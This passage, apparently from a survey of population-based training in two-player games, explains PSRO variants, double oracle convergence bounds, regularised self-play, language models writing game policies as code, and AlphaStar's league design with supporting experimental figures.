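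Payoff measures also have a cruder flaw: a learner can earn the reward by losing in a new way. Yao and colleagues therefore compare what policies do instead of how they score. Their measure finds the mixture of saved policies that behaves most like the learner and rewards the remaining difference in their choices of action. In Leduc poker, calculating it took about 8% of the running time. The weight $\lambda$ had a large effect on the exploitability of the final population:

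| Weight $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

A moderate reward cut exploitability by 40%, but a very large one was worse than none, presumably because winning then had too little influence on the learner's training. The best weight differed between games, and the paper gives no rule for choosing it. In Goofspiel, agents trained with the reward won 58% of their games against agents from ordinary PSRO.

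The theory behind the new measure is weaker than these results. Yao and colleagues prove that widening the range of behaviour that a population's mixtures can produce never raises population exploitability. But adding any policy, even a terrible one, never raises it, because the best mixture can give that policy zero probability. The proof doesn't show that the more unusual of two candidates is the better addition.

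Global PSRO, a 2026 method from Zhang and colleagues, compares the candidates directly. It trains responses to several mixtures, then estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding each response. It makes each estimate by training an opponent against the least exploitable mixture of the enlarged population. It keeps the best candidate and the opponent trained to test it, so each round adds two policies. Training a separate network for each response would take a lot of compute, so the method uses one network for all of them, as NeuPL does. With the same total amount of play, it reached lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO in several games.

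### Language models that write the policy

The loop can use any method that produces a good response to the chosen opponents, not just a neural network. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes each new policy as a Python program, and the rest of the loop is unchanged. The prompt contains the rules of the game, the required program format, and either the opponents' source code or a summary of how they play.

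The researchers compared three ways of producing a program. In the simplest, the model gets one attempt. In the second, the model is given its program's score against the equilibrium mixture and can revise the program up to ten times, stopping as soon as it no longer loses. The third uses AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary search described earlier, to develop many versions in parallel. The second method's stopping rule is lenient, since a copy of any policy in the equilibrium's support would also break even.

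People can read the resulting programs. One program plays repeated rock-paper-scissors in matches of 1,000 throws. It contains 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next move and gives far more weight to those that have worked recently. Another program, for Leduc poker, estimates how often the opponent folds, so it bluffs constantly against a player who always folds and stops bluffing against one who always calls. The code of a saved program like these stays the same, but the program still adapts to its opponent during a match.

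The information the model received about its opponents made a large difference. Hennes and colleagues tested the final rock-paper-scissors mixtures against 43 hand-written programs and recorded the worst average result against any of them. The figures below are losses minus wins over 1,000 throws, averaged over five runs, so lower is better.

| Method and form of the prompt | Only opponents with enough equilibrium weight | Top five opponents | No filter |
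|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, source code | 110 | 96 | 221 |
| One attempt, summaries | 111 | 94 | 67 |
| Revisions, source code | 183 | 38 | 83 |
| Revisions, summaries | 137 | 185 | 32 |

With no information about opponents, a single attempt gave a figure of 614. Showing the model only the opponents that mattered in the equilibrium was much better, but it was not the best choice in any row. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest policy, so the model is shown one opponent and writes a narrow counter to it. Showing the top five guarantees some variety, and with source code and revisions it cut the worst loss from 183 to 38.

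More context didn't always help. With summaries and revisions, the top five did worse than the equilibrium's opponents alone, though results varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance. Unfiltered source code did poorly in a single attempt, perhaps because it was too much to analyse at once, while unfiltered summaries gave the best results in both rows that used summaries. The explanation about narrow counters is plausible, but nobody tested it directly, for example by checking whether the weak programs specialised in one opponent. The wider prompts also changed only what the model saw. Its score still came from the equilibrium mixture, so a narrow counter would have scored just as well as before.

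*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loop to problems such as packing items into bins and planning delivery routes. A language model writes programs that solve the problems and programs that generate difficult ones, and each side trains against the other's equilibrium mixture. In one run, a generator produced items that seemed easy to pack at first but left awkward gaps later, and the next solver accepted a looser fit at first to avoid those gaps.

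The researchers always drew a small share of the training problems from a fixed generator, to stop the programs from specialising too early. The minimum probabilities in projected replicator dynamics have much the same purpose. When the researchers kept only the latest program on each side instead of a saved population, the solvers still beat those trained on a fixed set of problems but did worse than solvers from the full system, especially on larger and more structured route-planning problems.

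## Whether the loop reaches a robust strategy

The training loop always ends at a Nash equilibrium if the game is two-player and zero-sum with a finite number of policies, the meta-solver is a Nash solver, the payoff table is accurate, and the training step finds exact best responses. Real systems rarely meet the last two conditions. Even when every condition holds, the loop may need more rounds than is feasible, and stopping early can leave a strategy that is easier to beat than the one it started with.

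### Why double oracle must finish

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives a short proof that the loop reaches an equilibrium in any finite game. Such a game has finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that never choose at random, and one of these is always a best response. If both sides' best responses to the table's equilibrium are already in the table, neither response gains anything, because no saved policy gains against that equilibrium. No other policy can do better than a best response, so the table's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game, and the loop stops. If either response is new, it is added to a population, which can happen at most as many times as there are deterministic policies.

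In rock-paper-scissors the algorithm has to add every policy, because the only equilibrium uses all three hands and a population that lacks one cannot reproduce it. The same happens in a guessing game that Zhang and Sandholm describe, where one player writes down a string of binary digits and the other tries to guess it. The equilibrium uses every possible string, so with 20 digits each player needs more than a million of them. But the algorithm reaches a good approximation much sooner. After about 200 rounds both players have the same 100 strings, and exploitability is down to 0.01.

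Their "bigger-number" game has no such early approximation. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the higher number scores 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the highest number. If both populations start with 0, the best response is 1, because it scores 2 points and anything larger scores only 1. The best response to 1 is 2, and so on. Double oracle adds one number at a time, and a best response scores 2 points against its strategy in every round until the last. With 20-digit binary numbers, this takes about a million rounds.

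The delay arises because the equilibrium of the table is always the newest policy, and each best response is only one step better. Cycles play no part, since the higher number always wins in this game. Zhang and Sandholm note that double oracle usually does much better in practice, reaching strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds even in games far too large to enumerate.

Reinforcement learning weakens the guarantee further. If the learner always came within $\varepsilon$ of the best response, stopping when it found no gain would leave an exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$. But a neural network isn't guaranteed to come that close, and it may find no gain only because its training is stuck.

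### Why exploitability can rise between rounds

McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, show the problem with a game of three policies:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Second | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Third | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Suppose both players start with only the first policy. Its exploitability is 1, because the second policy beats it by 1. Both players add the second policy, and the equilibrium of the new table is to play it every time. But the third policy, which neither player has yet, beats the second by 2, so exploitability rises to 2. (McAleer and colleagues use the full sum, so their figures are 2 and 4.) In the next round both players add the third policy, and exploitability falls to zero. In a version with nine policies, exploitability rose in every round except the last.

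The population itself did not get worse. Playing the first policy two-thirds of the time and the second one-third limits any opponent to an average of 2/3. Population exploitability is the exploitability of this best available mixture. In the example, it falls from 1 to 2/3 and then to 0, while the exploitability of the Nash mixture goes from 1 to 2 and then to 0. Adding policies never makes the best available mixture worse, but that mixture can't be identified from the payoff table alone.

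This matters because developers working on large games stop long before the loop has converged. In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran PSRO on a simple hill-climbing game with continuous actions. PSRO's exploitability rose many times, and it took about 5 million episodes to return to the level of a randomly initialised policy.

### The limits of the payoff table

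Changing the meta-solver doesn't remove the risk of slow progress if the new one also calculates its probabilities from the payoff table alone, as Nash, uniform weights, projected replicator dynamics and alpha-rank all do. In the paper that introduced Global PSRO, Zhang and colleagues proved that for any such solver, any starting policy and any number $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ deterministic policies in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every policy. This holds even with exact best responses.

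The proof constructs the game to suit the solver. Imagine a designer who fills in the payoffs while the loop is running. The solver's output depends only on results between saved policies, so the designer can leave all the others blank. Once the solver has produced a mixture, the designer invents a policy that meets three conditions:

- It is the best response to the current mixture, so the loop adds it next.
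- It was not the best response to any earlier mixture. Otherwise the loop would already have added it.
- It beats every policy invented so far.

The final policy therefore beats all the others, which makes it the equilibrium, but the loop cannot reach it until it has added all the others. At some stages, a saved policy may already do so well against the mixture that the designer cannot make a new one do better. The loop then adds a copy of a policy it already has, and may do so forever. This is how alpha-rank failed in the five-policy game described earlier.

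Zhang and colleagues also proved that a solver designed for the same game could finish much faster. With 100 policies and an equilibrium that uses only one, it could take three rounds instead of 99. But designing that solver requires payoffs for policies that the loop has not found yet.

The theorem covers only the worst case, which is a different game for each meta-solver, and it gives no reason to think that poker or StarCraft resembles these games. It also concerns exact equilibria, so it leaves open how exploitable the population is before the loop reaches one. It does rule out a meta-solver that uses only the payoff table and is efficient in every game, so improving the worst case requires information from outside the population.

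### Anytime PSRO: choosing a safer mixture

Anytime PSRO gets this information by training an opponent that can play any policy. In the exact version, called anytime double oracle, each player chooses the mixture of saved policies with the best worst-case result against every policy in the full game. In the three-policy example, this mixture is two-thirds and one-third. Every mixture available in one round is still available in the next, so exploitability never rises, and a developer can stop after any round without ending up with a more exploitable strategy than before. The algorithm ends at a Nash equilibrium.

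Finding the safest mixture exactly is impractical in a large game. Anytime PSRO therefore starts with equal weights on the saved policies and trains one opponent against them by reinforcement learning. As the opponent improves, a no-regret algorithm shifts weight towards the saved policies that do best against it. The opponent joins the other player's population at the end of the round. If the opponent were an exact best response at every step, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the mixture could raise exploitability by at most $2\varepsilon$ between rounds. In practice the opponent always falls somewhat short of an exact best response, so this guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

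In McAleer and colleagues' experiments, Anytime PSRO beat ordinary PSRO in the 13-card version of Goofspiel and stayed ahead throughout the hill-climbing game. In Leduc poker with neural networks, it did about as well as PSRO, with a much smoother curve. A simpler version without neural networks did better than PSRO in Leduc poker, but its final exploitability was still much higher than that of specialised poker algorithms.

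The method improves how the mixture is chosen more than which policies are added. It still adds one best response at a time, usually a deterministic one, so in rock-paper-scissors it needs all three moves in its population. The exact version can also get stuck at high exploitability if several best responses are equally good and it keeps choosing one it already has.

### Self-Play PSRO: adding a policy that randomises

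A single policy that picks a hand at random would solve rock-paper-scissors as soon as it joined the population. Longer games give another reason to save such policies. Suppose a match consists of four throws, and the population contains only "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". The player draws one of these at the start, so the first throw is unpredictable, but it reveals the rest and the opponent can win the other three. A policy that chooses at random on every throw avoids this. McAleer and colleagues note that mixing only at the start of a match can be exponentially inefficient in the worst case.

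*Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with six hands in a ring, where each hand beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest. The paper states that the loop must add all six hands, but an even mixture of every second hand is already an equilibrium. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors is a clearer example.

The ideal policy to add would be an equilibrium strategy for the full game, but finding one is the original problem. Self-Play PSRO adds a rough approximation. During each round, it trains three things together:

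1. An opponent learns to beat the current mixture, as in Anytime PSRO.
2. A new policy learns to beat that opponent.
3. The weights on the saved policies and the new policy shift towards whatever does best against the opponent.

The system then saves the average of the new policy's behaviour over the round, as well as the usual best response. Averaging makes sense because policies that chase each other tend to circle an equilibrium, as in matching pennies. The new policy learns from games the system plays anyway, so it requires more computing but no more games.

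In Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, a small version of Battleship and four-throw rock-paper-scissors, Self-Play PSRO reached much lower exploitability than PSRO or Anytime PSRO in the early rounds. In four-throw rock-paper-scissors, the final mixture after five rounds gave much more weight to the averaged policies than to the ordinary best responses. But the averaged policy isn't guaranteed to be useful, and a changing policy makes it harder to find the right weights. McAleer and colleagues found that Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO. Switching to Anytime PSRO partway through helps, but they have no principled rule for when to switch.

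### Global PSRO: comparing possible additions

Global PSRO trains several candidate policies and keeps the one that most reduces population exploitability. Zhang and colleagues proved that it still reaches an equilibrium in a finite number of rounds if best responses are exact and the candidates always include the ordinary Nash response.

They also showed that it avoids the trap in some of the games built to defeat ordinary solvers. Suppose the equilibrium uses $S$ policies and the system compares $K$ candidates per round, one trained against the Nash mixture and the others against random mixtures. The expected number of policies it has to add is then at most

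$$2 + \frac{2S}{1-(1-c)^{K-1}}$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the game. With one policy in the equilibrium and a very large number of candidates, this comes to about four. The difficulty is that $c$ could be tiny, and the system would then need a huge number of candidates.

The experimental results are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same total amount of play, including the games that Global PSRO uses to compare candidates. These are the estimates of population exploitability for 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over four runs:

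| Method | After 38.4 million steps | After 76.8 million | After 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.569 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| PSRO, uniform | 0.369 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO, Nash | 0.411 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, alpha-rank | 0.292 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL, alpha-rank | 0.212 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.160 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

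Anytime PSRO had a large early lead over PSRO with Nash weights, but the lead was gone by the end. This fits the idea that a safer mixture helps most when the population is small. Global PSRO finished with about a quarter of the exploitability of either. When the researchers chose among the candidates at random, much of the benefit disappeared, so the gain came largely from comparing the candidates, not just from having more of them. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, PSRO with Nash weights was just as good or slightly better.

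The researchers estimated these figures by training opponents because Goofspiel is too large for exact calculation. A poorly trained opponent would make a population look safer than it is. But Global PSRO also reached lower population exploitability than ordinary PSRO in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where the researchers could calculate it exactly.

### A comparison with tuned self-play

All these experiments compared versions of PSRO with one another. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) asked whether any such method beats ordinary self-play when researchers tune both with equal care. They focused on imperfect-information games, in which some relevant information, such as an opponent's cards, is hidden from players. Ordinary self-play is most likely to cycle in these games.

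Most earlier researchers had calculated exact exploitability only for very small games. Leduc poker has just 936 information states, meaning the different situations a player can be in, given what they have seen and done so far. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exploitability exactly for five games with about 6 million to 27 million information states each:

- **Liar's Dice**, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and bids on the combined total of a chosen face.
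- **Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe**, which is noughts and crosses with the opponent's moves hidden.
- **Dark Hex**, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a 3×3 board without seeing each other's moves.
- **"Abrupt" versions** of the last two, in which a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn instead of trying again.

They tested seven learning methods. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods trained by self-play: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), phasic policy gradient (PPG) and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions in the direction that raises average reward. The other four were PSRO, NFSP (a neural form of fictitious play), R-NaD (an earlier regularised self-play method) and ESCHER, which uses counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard way of solving poker-like games.

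The researchers randomly chose 50 settings for each method, 350 in total, and ran each setting on every game with three random seeds, for 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best settings for each method and game with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs, so that lucky runs would not decide the result. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the experiment used more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

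None of PSRO, NFSP, ESCHER and R-NaD outperformed the three policy-gradient methods, which performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD came close in a few cases, but ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO did poorly in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and both abrupt games, but some of its runs found an equilibrium in Dark Hex, where the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. This may suit PSRO because it adds deterministic policies. Matches between the trained agents gave much the same ranking.

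The researchers also checked whether PSRO had too little training per response by trying another 50 settings with up to 160,000 episodes instead of 8,000. The table shows the exploitability that the best tenth of the settings matched or improved on. An exploitability of 1 means that a best response wins every game.

| Game | 125 to 8,000 episodes per response | 2,500 to 160,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
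| Dark Hex | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Training each response for longer made the results worse, probably because fewer rounds fit within the fixed 10 million steps. In a separate check, MMD reached about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. Those figures come from trained opponents instead of exact calculation, but the gap is too large for the difference in method to explain.

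### Why regularisation can stop the cycling

The successful self-play agents were trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. Rudolph and colleagues got the best average results with bonus weights between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Earlier researchers who used the defaults may therefore have underestimated self-play.

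Magnetic mirror descent shows how this works. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, introduced the method, which chooses the next policy $\pi_{t+1}$ as follows:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q_t(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

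Here $q_t(a)$ is the value of action $a$ against the current opponent, and KL measures how much two policies differ. The first term favours actions that score well. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy $\rho$, the "magnet". If the magnet gives every action equal probability, the second term acts as an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$. The last term keeps the new policy close to the current one, and a smaller $\eta$ means smaller steps.

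The effect is easy to see in matching pennies. As before, let $a$ and $b$ be the two players' probabilities of showing heads, minus one half. Ordinary self-play circles the equilibrium at $a=b=0$. Adding a pull of strength $\kappa$ towards the even mixture changes the equations to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 4b - \kappa a, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -4a - \kappa b$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium, $a^2+b^2$, now shrinks at the rate $2\kappa(a^2+b^2)$ instead of staying constant. The players still circle, but they spiral inwards. With steps of size $\eta$, each step multiplies the squared distance by

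$$(1-\kappa\eta)^2 + 16\eta^2$$

This is less than 1 only if $\eta < 2\kappa/(\kappa^2+16)$. The step size $\eta$ must therefore be smaller than about 0.118 when $\kappa = 1$, and smaller than about 0.0125 when $\kappa = 0.1$. A weak pull can stop the cycling only if the policy changes slowly.

The pull also introduces an error, because most games don't have an equilibrium in which every action is equally likely. Suppose one move is worth 0.1 more than the only alternative. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the policy still chooses the worse move about 12% of the time, and with $\alpha = 0.2$, about 38%. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that MMD with a fixed magnet converges to a "quantal response equilibrium", in which better actions are more likely but worse ones still have some probability, so its exploitability stays above zero.

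The obvious remedy is to weaken the pull as training goes on. This works well in practice, but *NashDreamer* reports that there is no known proof that MMD converges when the pull weakens or the magnet changes. Double oracle is proven to converge, but only under conditions that large systems can't meet.

### Regularised self-play in larger games

The most impressive result is in Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Ataraxos by self-play from scratch for a few thousand dollars. They started with a strong pull and large updates and reduced both together, broadly in line with the matching-pennies calculation. During a match, Ataraxos estimates the identities of the hidden pieces and searches ahead before each move.

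Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. The games took place over three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the agent would not adapt to his play. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

A version for Barrage Stratego, a game that researchers often cite as a success for PSRO, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four human players. Sokota and colleagues describe their result as the first time an AI has outperformed top human players at the game.

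*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) took up Rudolph and colleagues' question in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which two players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. The agent trained only against its current self, using PPO with an entropy bonus and a reward based only on whether it won or lost. Training started with the two bases close together, so that an untrained agent could win, and gradually moved them apart.

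After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent finished first in ten consecutive weekly rankings and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. An earlier agent from two of the same researchers used population-based self-play, human replays and extra rewards, but reached only the top 25. The two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to be a fair test of populations, but the later result shows that strong play in a complex game doesn't necessarily require a population.

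Straka and colleagues found that the agent played better with a running average of its network weights than with the latest weights. Blending past versions therefore helped even in this case, although the agent never trained against such a blend.

Neither result measures exploitability. People can miss weaknesses that a trained opponent would find, as happened with strong Go programs. Some of Ataraxos's strength comes from search, so its record does not show how well self-play works alone.

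### Is a population necessary?

The 2025 comparison arguably put PSRO at a disadvantage. Ten million steps is a small budget for a method that must solve a new learning problem in every round, and Zhang and colleagues used up to 15 times as many in Goofspiel. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only the original form of PSRO and trained its responses with DQN, while Zhang and colleagues used PPO. The starting value for the entropy bonus came from earlier work on MMD that included two of the five games, whereas PSRO's settings came mostly from general software examples.

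Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They point out that four of the five games are similar, that dozens of other versions of PSRO exist, and that all the methods still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps. They also ask readers to scrutinise their tuning, since they expected policy gradients to win. One of them, Samuel Sokota, led the development of MMD.

The small size of the games is another reason for caution. A standard solver that stores every situation separately reduces exploitability to about 0.001 or less in the four board games, so they don't require a neural network. They are useful as models of games that are too large to solve, but success in them may not carry over, particularly because a much larger game may have styles of play that self-play never discovers.

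Even so, the comparison seriously weakens the claim that a population is necessary. The main reason for using one is that self-play goes in cycles and leaves an exploitable policy. In these games, self-play with a suitable entropy bonus produced the least exploitable policies without saving any old opponents. The limited budget is also realistic, because the compute needed to train a full response in every round is one of PSRO's main drawbacks. The results in Stratego and Generals.io suggest that the finding is not limited to small games.

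The comparison is weaker evidence against the newer forms of PSRO. Zhang and colleagues tested Global PSRO only against other population methods, so their results don't show whether it beats regularised self-play. Rudolph and colleagues have released their exploitability software, so researchers could test this directly by training Global PSRO with PPO on the same five games, with equal tuning and several training budgets.

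## What population training achieved in StarCraft II and other games

The best-known success of population training is AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, which was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players in 2019. It trained in a "league", a population of learning agents and their frozen copies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the league as related to PSRO, but the league chose training opponents by win rate rather than by Nash equilibrium. Most of its learners were trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

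In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Each plays one of three races with different units: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. Players see only the areas near their own units, so they must send scouts to learn what the opponent is planning. AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a match lasted about ten minutes.

Trial and error alone is very unlikely to find a good strategy in such a game, so AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games. During later reinforcement learning, a penalty kept its choices close to those of the imitation agent. The main agents also sometimes earned extra reward for following a build order, the sequence in which a human player had made buildings and units.

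### Three kinds of agent

The league had twelve learners. Each of the three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, all of which began as copies of the imitation agent. Each learner periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent.

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Beat everyone | Beat the current main agents | Find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |
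| Saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Returns to the imitation agent | Never | After every saved copy | After a quarter of saved copies, at random |

The main agents were the agents DeepMind wanted to use. A main exploiter had to beat only them, so it could rely on a trick that would fail against any other opponent. Resetting the exploiter made it more likely to learn a different trick next time. The main agents were never reset, so they had to remain able to counter every trick they had met.

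A newly reset exploiter could lose almost every match and learn little. If its chance of beating the current main agent was below 20%, it played half its matches against earlier versions of the main agents, which were easier to beat.

The main agents divided their own matches as follows:

- 35% were self-play, against the current main agents.
- 50% were against all past players in the league, with priority for difficult ones.
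- 15% were against past main exploiters and any earlier main agents that the learner could no longer beat. If there were none, these matches became self-play.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Instead of drawing past players uniformly, as fictitious play does, prioritised fictitious self-play chooses them by the learner's results. If $x_B$ is the learner's probability of beating saved player $B$, the probability of drawing $B$ is

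$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

where the sum covers all the candidates. The league used two versions of $f$:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p, \qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$$

The first favours the opponents that beat the learner most often, and a larger $p$ concentrates the matches on fewer of them. The second favours opponents at about the learner's own level. The league used $f_{\text{hard}}$ by default and $f_{\text{var}}$ for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling. This is how each version would divide the matches among four opponents:

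| Learner's win rate | Uniform | Hard, $p=1$ | Hard, $p=2$ | Own level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 6.7% | 0.9% | 20.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 33.3% | 23.4% | 58.1% |
| 10% | 25% | 60.0% | 75.7% | 20.9% |

An opponent that the learner always beats disappears from training, but it returns if the learner forgets how to beat it. This works only if the win rates are up to date, so DeepMind ran extra matches throughout training to re-estimate them.

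Prioritised weights can resemble a Nash mixture. Under the hard version with $p=1$, a learner that plays exactly like A in the four-policy example from earlier sections would meet A, B, C and D in 32%, 13%, 39% and 16% of its matches. The Nash weights are 33%, 17%, 50% and 0%. But prioritised weights depend on the learner. One that plays like C would meet B most often, in 32% of its matches, because C wins least often against B. Like uniform weights, prioritised weights count every copy of an opponent separately.

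### What exploiters and past opponents added

DeepMind tested parts of the league separately in a smaller experiment on one map, with Protoss against Protoss and 10 billion training steps. The ratings below use an Elo scale on which a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in Elite bot scores 603. The last column gives relative population performance, which here is one population's win rate against another when each plays its best mixture, so 50% is even.

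| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped, and the effect on the population measure was large. This is good evidence for the central idea of the league, but the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, which may have favoured agents that had trained against similar ones. A league with exploiters also takes more compute to train, because exploiters are extra learners.

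A second comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. The researchers measured forgetting by taking the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions at each point in training, then averaging these rates over time.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritised past players | 1540 | about 70% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
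| Prioritised past players only | 1273 | about 70% |
| Uniform past players only | 1143 | about 70% |

Self-play was almost as strong as the best mixture, since a gap of 21 Elo points means winning barely more than half of the games. But on average some earlier version could beat the self-play agent more often than not. Elo ratings alone would not have revealed this weakness.

Agents trained only against past players could still beat old opponents but were much weaker overall, probably because they played too few games against opponents as good as themselves. The mixture combined the speed of self-play with the other two schemes' better performance against old opponents.

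### Human data and scale

The same experiments show that the league could not have succeeded without human data. Agents trained without it reached a rating of only 149, below the game's Very Easy bot at 418. Imitation alone reached 936. Starting reinforcement learning from the imitation agent raised this to 1020, and adding the penalty for moving away from that agent raised it to 1400. Extra reward for following human build orders brought it to 1540, the starting point for the exploiter comparisons.

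In these short runs, human data added almost 1,400 points and the two kinds of exploiter added 284. These gains could change with more training, and an agent without human data might eventually catch up. Even so, the final agent's rank is weak evidence of what a league could do from scratch.

The penalty has much the same form as the one that keeps a policy close to a reference policy in regularised self-play. Here the reference is human play. Vinyals and colleagues use it to keep a wide range of human strategies in training. It may also have reduced cycling, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

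The evidence on scale is weaker because none of these comparisons varied the computing power. Each of the twelve learners used 32 of Google's third-generation tensor processing units (TPUs) for 44 days, with 16,000 matches running at once, and the league produced almost 900 saved players. The paper does not show how much of this computing was necessary for AlphaStar's success.

### Testing the finished league

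Vinyals and colleagues used Nash equilibria to analyse the league. At each point in training, they calculated the equilibrium of all the players saved so far, and most of the weight was on recent players. One player saved on day 20, for example, stayed in the equilibrium for five days, until newer agents dominated it. They take the weight on recent players as a sign that the league was neither cycling nor getting worse.

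The full payoff table was far from transitive. Counting only win rates of 70% or more, it contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles with at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. Part of this gap exists because there were fewer main agents than exploiters. At the reported training speed, main agents would account for roughly 290 of the 900 players, which makes trios of main agents about 30 times rarer than trios with at least one exploiter. But cycles among main agents were about 15,000 times rarer, so the main agents were much more transitive than the exploiters.

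These results concern only players inside the league. To test the main agents against outside players, DeepMind trained 17 validation agents without exploiters, each following a chosen strategy such as attacking early with flying units. The main agents did better against them as training went on. Because the main agents had never trained against these opponents, this improvement is stronger evidence of robustness than the equilibrium weights are. However, the validation agents used the same learning method and human data, so they may have shared some of the main agents' blind spots.

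AlphaStar then played people on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts. The final agents were rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three reached Grandmaster level, the highest league, and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The imitation agent had ranked above 84% of players.

Opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so they had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues say the matches "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

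Some players beat AlphaStar without any preparation. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that the released recordings show Grandmaster players easily defeating it with uncommon strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive cannons next to the opponent's base at the start of the match. DeepMind gives a cannon rush as an example of the strategies in its validation set, so an agent can do well against one version of a strategy and still lose to a person who plays it differently.

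An earlier version of AlphaStar used a Nash equilibrium more directly. According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, the company drew a different agent for each game of its exhibition matches from the equilibrium of a 14-day league. This made it harder for the players to use what they had learned in earlier games. The agents beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each, although Wünsch was not playing his usual race. These agents could view the whole map without moving a camera. A prototype that had to move the camera, and had trained for only seven days, lost its one game against Komincz.

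### A smaller league lost its variety

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent tried league training with much less computing than AlphaStar used. In *TStarBot-X*, they trained an agent to play Zerg against Zerg on one map. AlphaStar's league generated game data about 73 times as fast as theirs.

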